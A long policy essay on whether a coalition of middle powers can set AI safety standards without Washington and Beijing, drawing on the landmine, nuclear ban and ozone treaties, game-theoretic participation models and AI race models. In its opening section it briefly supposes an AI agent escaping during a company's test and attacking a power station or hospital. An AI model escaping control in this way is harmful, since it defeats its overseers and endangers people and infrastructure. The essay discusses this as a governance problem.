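After Trump and Xi met later that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. China's statement called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The different names may be only diplomatic wording, but they could also mean that China wants to discuss more than superintelligence or is reluctant to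 adopt an American framing.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped during a test and attacked a Chinese power station, Washington could quickly tell Beijing that it had not ordered the attack. No coalition of middle powers could give that assurance. If the talks ever produced limits on training, or inspections that both countries accepted, they would also do more for safety than any agreement among developers and states behind the frontier.

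But a channel between two governments doesn't help a third that isn't on it. If the same agent attacked a hospital in Oslo, Norway would have to rely on somebody to contact it. Washington and Beijing also have little reason to discuss how Mistral or Cohere tests its models. Those jobs would still require a coalition, which could keep working if the dialogue stopped again. Chatham House suggests that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host private channels in case it does.

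Better relations between the two powers could weaken middle powers in another way. Kazakhstan and the Emirates get good offers partly because Washington and Beijing are competing for partners, and a settlement might reduce that competition. The best time for a coalition to agree on its incident form is therefore while the dialogue is still new. Washington and Beijing might adopt a definition of an incident that twenty other governments already use, but once they have written their own, they are unlikely to reopen it just because Norway and Kenya prefer another.

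## Earlier agreements made without the leading powers

The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel landmines, and the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither, so both treaties show what other countries can do about a dangerous technology without them. Members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade with countries that stayed out, as the proposed treaty on superintelligence would. But the protocol had strong American backing, so it can't show what countries could achieve without a leading power.

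### How the landmine ban escaped a consensus rule

In May 1996, governments reviewing a UN convention on conventional weapons agreed to restrict landmines but not to ban them, because any one government could block a decision. The Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva, had the same rule, and its members included all but two of the countries that the Arms Control Association expected to refuse a ban.

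Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed both forums. In October 1996 he invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a complete ban. In Brussels in June 1997, 97 governments signed a declaration accepting Austria's draft as the basis for negotiation, according to a history on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu. Opponents could attend the final talks, which Norway hosted in Oslo that September, but a two-thirds majority could outvote them. The United States asked for several changes, including an exception for Korea, and the others refused.

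The International Campaign to Ban Landmines, a coalition of charities and activists, lobbied governments throughout and had observers at the Oslo talks. In December 1997, fourteen months after Axworthy's invitation, 122 countries signed the treaty. Governments were already somewhat receptive to the campaign, since the UN General Assembly had voted for a ban by 155 to none in December 1996, according to a Bulgarian government history.

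### What changed among countries that stayed out

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), by the campaign group ICBL-CMC. More than fifty countries once made anti-personnel mines. The report listed twelve non-members, including Singapore, that still made them or had not ruled out doing so. Of these, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively producing or developing them.

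The United States also largely followed the treaty for two decades without joining it. It stopped making the mines in 1997 and hardly used them after the 1991 Gulf War. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower argues that the treaty influenced even governments that rejected it, because they came to have to justify using mines. This is plausible, but the American moratorium on exports began in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty can't have caused all of the restraint.

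The restraint has also weakened. The Biden administration sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in late 2024, despite its own policy against exporting them. The Trump administration then reversed earlier limits on American use, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026). Russia has laid at least thirteen types of mine in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the campaign began reporting in 1999.

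Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the mine ban treaty, accounted for half of these casualties, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The stigma against mines seems to have worked best on governments that had little need for them.

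A government that stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty lost little except reputation. Members may not sell it mines, but they don't restrict other trade with it. The treaty has depended on money from the United States, which is not a member but was among the three largest donors to mine clearance and related work in 2024. When the US government froze foreign aid, programmes around the world suffered.

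### Why Finland and its neighbours left

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited the threat from Russia. According to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026), no humanitarian disarmament treaty had ever lost so many members.

The armed forces of Finland, Latvia and Estonia had recently seen little need for mines. The Finnish military wrote in 2022 that it did not consider them critical. Latvia's commander said in January 2024 that more modern weapons could do the same job, and Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee in December 2024 that the country could defend itself without leaving the mine ban treaty. Three months later, the Baltic and Polish defence ministers recommended withdrawal.

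*Från umbärlig till nödvändig?*, a study of the Finnish case by Sweden's defence research agency (FOI), gives most weight to new assessments of Russian tactics after the fighting in Ukraine. It also mentions political shifts in Finland and the United States, and Finland's demographics and economy. In a statement quoted by RBC, President Alexander Stubb pointed to the long border with Russia, which never joined the treaty. A year later, Stubb launched the AI appeal with Norway.

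In October 2024, Finland joined the other Nordic countries in urging every state to sign the treaty. Less than six months later, it announced that it was preparing to leave. All five states that left had also voted for the yearly UN resolution supporting the ban. Such votes, like signatures on the 2026 AI appeals, are weak evidence of what a government will do when the commitment becomes hard to keep.

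Poland now plans to acquire almost 15 million mines, and Finland intends to start making one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). But Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in the mine ban treaty, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. The treaty still has 162 members. Security pressure made leaving more attractive, but governments under similar pressure made different choices.

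The exit rules may have encouraged early departures. A member must give six months' notice, and its withdrawal can't take effect while it is fighting a war. A government that expects to need mines in a war therefore has a reason to leave while it is still at peace. Ukraine did not leave in time. In July 2025 it declared the treaty "suspended", which the treaty does not allow, and it has since made and used mines while still a member.

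#### Seeing a breach and settling it

A landmine is a physical object that people can photograph, date and often trace to a manufacturer. In July 2025 Thai soldiers were injured on the Cambodian border, and Thailand accused Cambodia, another member of the Mine Ban Treaty, of laying new mines. A mine expert who examined the images thought the mines had been in the ground for no more than a few months. Cambodia denied laying them.

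Thailand used the treaty's procedure for requesting clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and Cambodia replied in October. By then the two countries had fought for four days. Outsiders could see enough within weeks to suspect a breach, but the procedure did not quickly determine who was responsible.

### The nuclear ban and its missing members

Twenty years after Ottawa, campaigners and governments including Austria, Mexico and South Africa used a similar method against nuclear weapons. They moved negotiations from the Conference on Disarmament to a conference convened by the General Assembly, where no single country could block the text. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to take part, voted against, and Singapore abstained.

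The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from allowing another country to deploy them on their territory, according to the United Nations' *Second Meeting of State Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2023). None of its 75 members has nuclear weapons or belongs to NATO. Japan, South Korea and Australia, which also rely on American nuclear protection, have not joined. Norway hosted the first conference on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons in 2013 but did not take part in the treaty negotiations.

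Security pressure therefore shaped the membership from the start. Most of the countries that joined had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, so they could act without the nuclear powers but had few weapons or policies to give up. International inspectors check members' nuclear material, but the ban doesn't give them access to the arsenals of countries outside it or restrict ordinary trade with those countries.

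#### Whether nuclear-armed states behaved differently

There is little sign that the treaty banning nuclear weapons has restrained the states that have them. The president of the General Assembly told the treaty's first review conference that the world has more than 12,000 nuclear warheads and that the total is expected to grow (UA.News, *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN*, 2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Yusupov, 2026) reports that nuclear-armed states also increased spending on their arsenals. The war in Ukraine and rivalry between Washington and Beijing would probably have pushed arsenals up anyway, so these trends suggest that any effect of the ban was small but can't prove that it had none.

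All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the review conference. Melissa Parke, who leads the main campaign for the ban, nonetheless claimed that it had influenced them. Britain opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France expanded compensation for test victims during the conference, according to WSOC-TV's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The timing gives her claim some support, but veterans had been campaigning for years, and neither measure reduces either country's nuclear arsenal.

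The ban could still work slowly by changing public opinion in democracies. Stephen Herzog, Jonathon Baron and Rebecca Davis Gibbons tested this in "Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty" (2022), a US survey experiment. They found that hearing the government's arguments against the treaty reduced people's support for joining it. So a leading power can campaign against a standard as well as ignore it.

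### How the ozone treaty made joining pay

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. Members of the Montreal Protocol first agreed to halve their CFC consumption by the end of the 1990s and later to end it almost entirely.

Article 16 of the Montreal Protocol delayed the treaty's start until at least eleven members had ratified it and together accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Early signatories therefore didn't have to cut CFCs while most of their competitors did not. This threshold was based directly on use of the harmful chemicals, whereas the superintelligence proposal uses share of population and economic output.

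Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year. Members would later also ban imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, and a 1990 amendment barred all members from exporting CFCs to non-members. A country could be exempted from these restrictions without signing if it complied with the protocol's limits and supplied data to prove it.

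The economist Scott Barrett explains in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) how such a clause can create a tipping point. Suppose a country has 20 units of trade in the affected goods, and giving up CFCs would cost it 4. Joining would end its trade with outsiders, while staying out would end its trade with members. When members account for 13 of the 20 units, joining costs 11 (7 in lost trade plus 4) and staying out costs 13, so the country is better off joining. When they account for only 10, joining costs 14 and staying out costs 10, so it is better off staying out.

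On these invented figures, a country gains from joining only once members have more than 12 units of the trade. If two large economies with half the trade refuse to join, the members can never pass 12 units, and the clause gives everyone else a reason to stay out. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because the largest users of CFCs supported it.

The United States had good reasons to do so. Barrett cites American government estimates that cutting CFCs without other countries would have brought it about $1.4 trillion in long-run benefits, mainly by preventing cancers, at a cost of about $21 billion. American manufacturers were also developing substitutes to sell. Few countries could have expected such a large return from acting alone.

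South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars with air conditioning, joined in 1992 partly because of the trade clause. Poorer countries needed incentives as well as the trade threat, so they received ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 richer members created a fund to help pay for new equipment. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Every UN member has since joined and none has left, though CFCs had far less military importance than mines or nuclear weapons.

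Scientists could even detect cheating from abroad. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned CFC had risen by about a quarter since 2012. A year later Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, using air measurements from South Korea and Japan, two middle powers that could not inspect China themselves. Emissions then fell.

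### What carries over to AI

A country that clears its own minefields becomes safer whatever its neighbours do. Testing Mistral's and Cohere's models before release would similarly bring some local benefit, even if OpenAI tested nothing. A ban on superintelligence among countries that aren't building it would be more like the nuclear treaty, because most members could comply without changing what they do.

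Once an open-weight model is public, anyone with enough skill and computing power can examine it, much as outsiders can examine a landmine. Closed models are much harder to check, and no outside measurement, such as an air sample, can show that an agent escaped during a company's internal test. The landmine campaign's yearly report is still worth copying. Independent researchers could publish a list of which Paris Call signatories had disclosed test results or reported incidents, and which had done neither. This would cost little and not need the US government's permission.

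The Montreal Protocol's exemption for countries that complied without joining is probably its most useful feature for AI. The EU, Japan and Canada could accept a model that passed their tests even if the United States had not joined their agreement. OpenAI could then keep selling there, much as chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs.

Border controls would catch less, however. The ozone treaty's members considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them, and decided in 1993 that this was not feasible. AI poses the same difficulty, because customs officers can't tell from a medicine or a car part which model helped design it.

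AI differs from ozone-depleting chemicals most in its military value. Five countries withdrew from the landmine ban even though several of their armies had recently judged mines dispensable, and governments may well consider advanced AI more important to their defence. Members might therefore abandon a limit on their models' capabilities in a crisis. Rules on incident reporting give a threatened government less reason to leave, because it can follow them without giving up a weapon. Exempting defence, as the EU's AI Act does, would further reduce the pressure to leave, but it would put military models outside the standard.

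## Whether a coalition far behind the frontier can hold

The Montreal Protocol had American support from the start, and its trade penalties gave countries a reason to join. A coalition of middle powers on AI would lack that support and would probably have weaker trade penalties. Whether its members stayed would depend on what they gave up to comply, how much risk compliance removed, what they got in return and what they could get elsewhere. A small model with invented numbers can illustrate how these factors interact.

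### How many members an agreement needs

Suppose twenty governments are considering a common standard for testing AI models before release. Each country that complies loses 10 units of benefit because of the tests, later releases and the chance that a developer moves abroad. Its compliance also makes every country safer, itself included, which is worth 3 units to each. A government that complied alone would lose 10 units and gain 3, so none does. If all twenty complied, each would lose 10 units and gain 60.

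An agreement among three members is not worth having, because each would get 9 at a cost of 10. With four members, each would get 12, a net gain of 2. The minimum number of members is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up, and 10 ÷ 3 rounds up to four.

A fifth government would do better to stay out. As a member it would get 15 and give up 10, a net gain of 5, but outside it gets 12 from the other four without complying. So four countries comply and the other sixteen free ride. Together the twenty gain 200 units, a fifth of the 1,000 they would gain if everyone complied.

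The four members would like to free ride too. If one left and the other three carried on, the leaver would get 9 instead of 2. But those three would each lose 1 by carrying on, so they would give up and the leaver would get nothing. That threat keeps all four in. It no longer works with five members, because everyone knows the remaining four would still gain from continuing.

This is a simplified version of a model from Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998). He was looking for self-enforcing agreements, which countries keep out of self-interest because no higher authority can make them. In the model, fear of collapse holds a coalition together only at its minimum size, which is a problem for anyone who wants a large one.

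In theory, the twenty governments could do better if they deal with each other for decades, because they could all promise to stop complying forever if anyone ever cheated, which would deter cheating. Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate. If one country cheated, the other nineteen would each lose 47 units a year by carrying out the threat, so they would meet and agree to forget it.

He therefore looks for punishments that the other members would want to carry out. In the best one he finds, the cheater has to comply alone for a while and the others take a break. In a group of four, each of the others gets 3 during the break and would get only 2 by resuming at once, so they carry out the punishment. In a group of five, resuming at once would give each of them 5, so they would let the cheater off, and the limit is again four members.

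Real agreements are less all-or-nothing. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* describes models in which the remaining members reduce their effort when a country leaves, which hurts both that country and themselves. After a departure, an AI coalition could similarly drop its most expensive tests but keep its incident reports.

### What changes when most of the risk is elsewhere

In the first example, the standard covered all of the risk, but a standard for Mistral's, Cohere's and Naver's models would not, because stronger American and Chinese models would still be sold. If the standard covered only a fifth of the risk, each member's compliance would be worth 0.6 to every country instead of 3. The agreement would then need seventeen members, and each would have a net gain of only 0.2. If the standard covered less than a sixth of the risk, even all twenty governments would be too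 few.

Those seventeen members would achieve 34 of the 40 units that full compliance could now produce. Participation is far broader than in the first example, but the agreement achieves about a sixth as much. Barrett shows that, in his model generally, countries can sustain wide cooperation mostly when they have little to gain from it. So we can infer very little about how much the September call will do from the number of governments that signed it.

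Barrett (2000), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, adds that free riding can take the form of weak terms in a treaty that everyone joins. The governments all promise too little because they could not enforce anything more demanding. The Paris Call's promise of outside evaluation "where appropriate" looks like an example. But Barrett thinks a broad, shallow treaty can be the better choice when the total cost falls as more countries take part, and shared testing is a fairly good example of that.

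### Rewards for members

A club benefit, such as recognition of a member's test results, makes joining more attractive because free riders do not get it. If membership brings benefits worth 8, the net cost of complying falls from 10 to 2, and four members are again enough even though the standard reaches only a fifth of the risk. If the benefits are worth 9.4, a country breaks even by joining whatever the others do, and with any larger benefit it gains even if nobody else has joined.

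| Case | Cost minus club benefit | Benefit to every country from each member | Members needed | What a member gains by leaving a larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reaches all the risk | 10 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Standard reaches a fifth of the risk | 10 | 0.6 | 17 | 9.4 |
| The same, with a club benefit of 8 | 2 | 0.6 | 4 | 1.4 |
| The same, with a club benefit of 9.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
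| Incident reporting only, cheaper and half as useful | 1 | 0.3 | 4 | 0.7 |

The last row is a reminder that governments can also make an agreement easier to keep by asking for less.

Assuming a fixed club benefit overstates the value of joining a small club. Recognition of Canadian tests is worth much less to Cohere if only two governments grant it than if nineteen do. Suppose instead that membership is worth 1 unit for every other member. A country then loses slightly by joining nine others and gains by joining ten. An empty club and a full one are therefore both stable, and it is difficult to get from the first to the second.

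*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) finds that linking trade to a public good produces, at best, a game of this kind. According to *Earth stewardship*, the economist William Nordhaus has proposed a climate club along these lines, whose members would give each other trade benefits that outsiders don't get.

A minimum number of ratifications, like the Montreal Protocol's, would get governments past the difficult stage when only some of them have joined. Barrett suspects that most such clauses help countries coordinate but do little to deter free riding, because membership usually ends up well above the minimum.

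A serious weakness of rewards is that a country can take them and still cheat. Barrett argues that an agreement strong enough to stop members leaving also secures compliance, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like a country that has left. But his model assumes that everyone can see what everyone else does. A government that collected a club benefit of 8 while its developers secretly skipped the tests would save 10 and lose only 0.6. This matters a lot for AI, because a badly run test and a good one can produce the same one-page summary. Members should probably recognise each other's results only if another institute can rerun a sample of the tests.

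### Offers from outside

In the earlier four-member agreement, each member is 2 ahead. If Washington offers one of them chips or early access to a model, worth 3, to leave, it accepts and the other three give up. An offer worth 3 has then destroyed an agreement worth 200 to the twenty countries. The patron may just want the country's data centres on its own terms, without being hostile to testing.

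The other three could try to outbid the patron. Each is 2 ahead, so together they could offer up to 6, and the patron would have to offer more than 8. This may work once, but every member would then have a reason to say that it had an offer too. Barrett's reading of the Montreal Protocol is also discouraging, because payments made the treaty attractive to poor countries but getting rich countries to pay became the hard part.

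A larger club benefit would protect the coalition better. If membership brought 12 units in the case where the standard reaches a fifth of the risk, a member would lose 2.6 units by leaving, so a small offer would not persuade it to leave. A bigger offer could, but the others would stay because each would still be better off as a member.

An outside offer threatens the coalition only if a country would have to leave to accept it. The Emirates can buy American chips and still test Falcon models to a common standard, as long as Washington does not object to the standard. The coalition therefore has a reason to begin with rules that place little burden on patrons such as the United States, though such rules also leave most of the risk unaddressed.

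Barrett assumes that all countries are the same size, which is wrong here. If the EU's compliance were worth 6 to everyone in the first example, the EU and two ordinary members would be enough, while three ordinary members would not. The EU would then find it hard to free ride, because its departure would end a small agreement. Norway would be more tempted to free ride, because its departure from a group that included the EU and several others would change little.

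### What race models say about the followers

The participation model treats the burden of complying as fixed. But part of that burden is losing ground to competitors, which is the focus of models of technology races.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Care slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. How it values a rival's success depends on its "enmity", which ranges from 0, where it doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

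When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30% chance of success. If it lets the leader win, there is a 60% chance of a success that it values half as much as its own, which also comes to 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader were more careful than this, the second team would try to overtake.

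When the lead is 0.05, the leader's safety level is only 0.1 and a disaster is 90% likely, but the leader can choose total safety once its lead reaches 0.5.

Only the second-place team affects the leader's choice, so a developer that is far behind has no influence on it. Mistral doesn't push OpenAI to cut corners, and OpenAI could not relax if Mistral became more careful. Google and Anthropic, which are within a point or two of each other on the main index, are the ones that affect its choice. A coalition of followers can therefore adopt strict standards without changing who wins the race, but this won't make the winner any safer.

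A different version of the model is less favorable to a joint middle-power laboratory. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each becomes less careful as the number of teams grows. At maximum enmity, and with capability varying between 0 and 1, teams choose a safety level of 0.5 when there are two of them and 0.2 when there are five. But this version gives every team an equal chance of being the most capable, which poorly describes a laboratory that everyone knows is far behind.

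#### Close rivals behind the leader

Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety because they assume that the first transformative AI determines the outcome. Today's risks are spread across more developers. A follower's model can help someone attack a hospital even if its developer never gets close to the frontier.

The followers also compete with each other for customers. When a German ministry wants a supplier that is not American or Chinese, OpenAI's lead doesn't matter, and Mistral and Cohere are competing with each other. Armstrong and colleagues don't apply their formula to contests like this one, and the exact numbers wouldn't mean much if they did. But by the same logic, two closely matched rivals will probably be tempted to skimp on testing even if a third company is far ahead of both. This seems to me the best argument for a standard among followers, because it would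 bind the companies that are racing each other.

Later models with unequal competitors mostly have two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* has a leading state and a lagging one, each of which either pauses or races at a 15% risk of catastrophe. When they are nearly level and each fears losing more than it fears a catastrophe, both race. In another case, the leader fears a catastrophe enough to pause, but the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking it and races, so the danger can come from the follower. This case fits China much better than Canada, which has almost no chance of overtaking the leader.

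*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and makes its two players equal, though it acknowledges that the real race may include companies and smaller states. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) points to older work on patent races, in which firms that fall behind can become discouraged. Aleph Alpha's retreat from frontier models looks like an example. A discouraged follower is at least unlikely to take reckless risks to catch up.

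*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises two results that also bear on followers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. If this holds behind the frontier, the merger of Cohere and Aleph Alpha should help slightly. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace.

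This last finding seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who find that more information makes things worse. But the teams in their model choose once and cannot make a deal, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose how fast to advance. Learning that a rival is close is alarming to a team that can only race, but it helps firms that have agreed to go slowly check that the agreement is being kept.

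None of these models includes a group of followers that compete with one another while a leader is far ahead. Somebody should model this situation, because most of the world's AI developers are in it.

#### An experiment with real people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants race each other by repeatedly choosing between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice raised the risk that a player would suffer a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one in five chance of being the last.

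The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People were no more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants and found that players had nearly twice the odds of making an unsafe choice if their opponent had just made one. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose unsafe development more often.

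The paper's title is based on this second pattern, which is the weaker of the two. In the full analysis, it was statistically significant only when the researchers also accounted for each player's first move. The players also started level and could see how to catch up if they fell behind, so the experiment applies more to Mistral and Cohere than to Mistral and OpenAI. For a coalition of close rivals, the copying matters most. If one developer visibly skips its tests, the others may well follow, and early good behaviour could spread too.

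### Leicht's case against trying

Leicht thinks middle powers cannot steer frontier development and should stop trying. He sees little practical meaning in the legal distinction between steering development and only setting conditions for entering a market, which a defender of European rules might draw. If a company can't afford to leave the market or build a separate product for it, the conditions govern how it develops its models, as supporters of the EU's rules intended.

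He accepts that the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice is an effective tool on paper. But when a rule starts to hurt a frontier developer, the developer can ask the American government for help, and he expects the EU to back down. He also doubts that the EU's transparency rules add enough to California's Senate Bill 53 to have justified the effort.

I find his point about timing the hardest to answer. He says foreign regulation works best when few politicians are watching. Mid-level officials agree on technical provisions, companies build compliance departments around them, and the rules are difficult to remove by the time anyone objects. The EU's data protection law benefited from this. AI is now a major political issue, and Washington watches closely for foreign rules on its technology companies. He doesn't expect a Democratic administration to be much more welcoming.

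Trying anyway also uses up safety organisations' limited staff and money, in his view, and lets American opponents dismiss safety rules as European imports.

He thinks middle powers should work on what happens after a model arrives. Criminals may target rich countries whose governments have been slow to prepare. The United States might respond to misuse by regulating the models, but he thinks the EU couldn't do that and would have to pay for defences instead. Middle powers also can't easily tax an American laboratory that takes over their citizens' work, so they need economic plans of their own. Badly managed AI could also make wars more likely, if a country believes its advantage is temporary or its chance to catch up is disappearing.

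This is a good list, and several items would be worth doing even if a safety coalition succeeded. His objection also does not rule out a coalition that governs only its members' own developers.

### Market conditions, supply chains and neutral evaluation

The EU has begun to test Leicht's prediction. Since August, its AI Office has demanded information from leading developers, and OpenAI and Anthropic have filed incident reports. That is more than he might have expected, but it hasn't yet hurt any developer. If the Commission opens the investigations Bloomberg reported and then drops them under American pressure, the most important part of his prediction will have been correct.

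A comparison by Gomez and colleagues (2026), cited by Schwab and colleagues, is better evidence against his claim that the EU adds little to California's law. It found that the two laws define harms differently. California's "critical safety incidents" have no direct equivalent in the EU's rules. Each regulator will therefore receive reports of some events that the other doesn't, and a middle power with access to both sets of reports would know more than one with access to only one set.

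Schwab and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on deployment rules alone. Whether a model can produce sexual images of children depends on its training data and safety training, so the ability is already there by the time a government regulates the people using it. Outside the EU, most middle powers already put their duties on users and sellers, which is close to what Leicht wants. As a result, enforcement usually begins only after somebody has been harmed.

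Leicht is right that a chip-supply embargo could ruin the country that imposed it. A supplier could instead use its position without making threats, for instance by asking to join discussions about testing when it negotiates a new chip factory or data centre. But this won't persuade a company to give up a model it badly wants to release.

The most promising role for middle powers is probably evaluation. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals that offers about $10 million in grants, suggests that they could evaluate models independently and verify agreements as neutral parties. Leicht and Bengio are both among its advisers. Leicht may not endorse every idea in it, but the two camps are evidently close enough to work together.

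A neutral evaluator needs skill, trust and access, but no power over the companies. It would be valuable in the situation Fudenberg and Koh describe, where hidden capabilities make it hard for rivals to slow down. Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests it should be careful about what it publishes. Telling two rivals that they are almost level could make both speed up, while confirming that each has kept its promises would do less harm. Access is the weak point, because American companies can withdraw it and their government can order them to.

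### Whether the rules can be ready in time

The remaining reply to Leicht is that followers have time. Cohere has not built a model with the abilities that now worry OpenAI's testers, so Canada can write its rules before Cohere does. By then other people will have found many of the dangers and written tests for them.

The time this gives them depends on their lag. Epoch AI's October 2025 estimate of three months fits the best Chinese open-weight models, but Mistral and Cohere are further behind. Index scores don't convert neatly into months, but one to two years is a reasonable working guess for those two.

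Companies needed almost nine months after the Seoul summit to write their frameworks. The network of safety institutes published its first full guidance twenty months after its founding, and that guidance covered only automated tests. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models until August 2026.

With a two-year lag, a government could have a company framework and some shared testing methods ready before its own developers reached today's frontier. With a one-year lag, it could have only the framework ready. A law it started drafting today would probably be late in either case. The reply therefore holds for Canada's testing institute, but much less well for its parliament.

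It fails altogether for dangers that come from abroad. Canadians can download a Chinese model that may be only months behind the leaders instead of waiting for Cohere. The three-month figure is the relevant one for protecting hospitals and power stations, and no rule-making process in this field has been that fast, so Leicht's defences against misuse are the better investment there.

Another problem with early rules is that governments will find them easy to sign before they require any sacrifice. A promise to hold back dangerous models demands almost nothing of Cohere while it has none. Keeping that promise becomes much harder when a model reaches the danger level and a competitor is about to release something similar. In the participation model, this is like moving from the less demanding agreement in the last row of the table, which needs four members, to the more demanding one in the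 second row, which needs seventeen. Finland similarly stayed in the landmine treaty while its army saw little need for mines, and left when that changed.

Governments could prepare for this by building the club benefit before the rule becomes burdensome. If Canada, Norway and Singapore already relied on each other's test results and shared a testing team by then, they would lose those benefits by leaving. If the benefits were worth 8 by that point, four members would still be enough.
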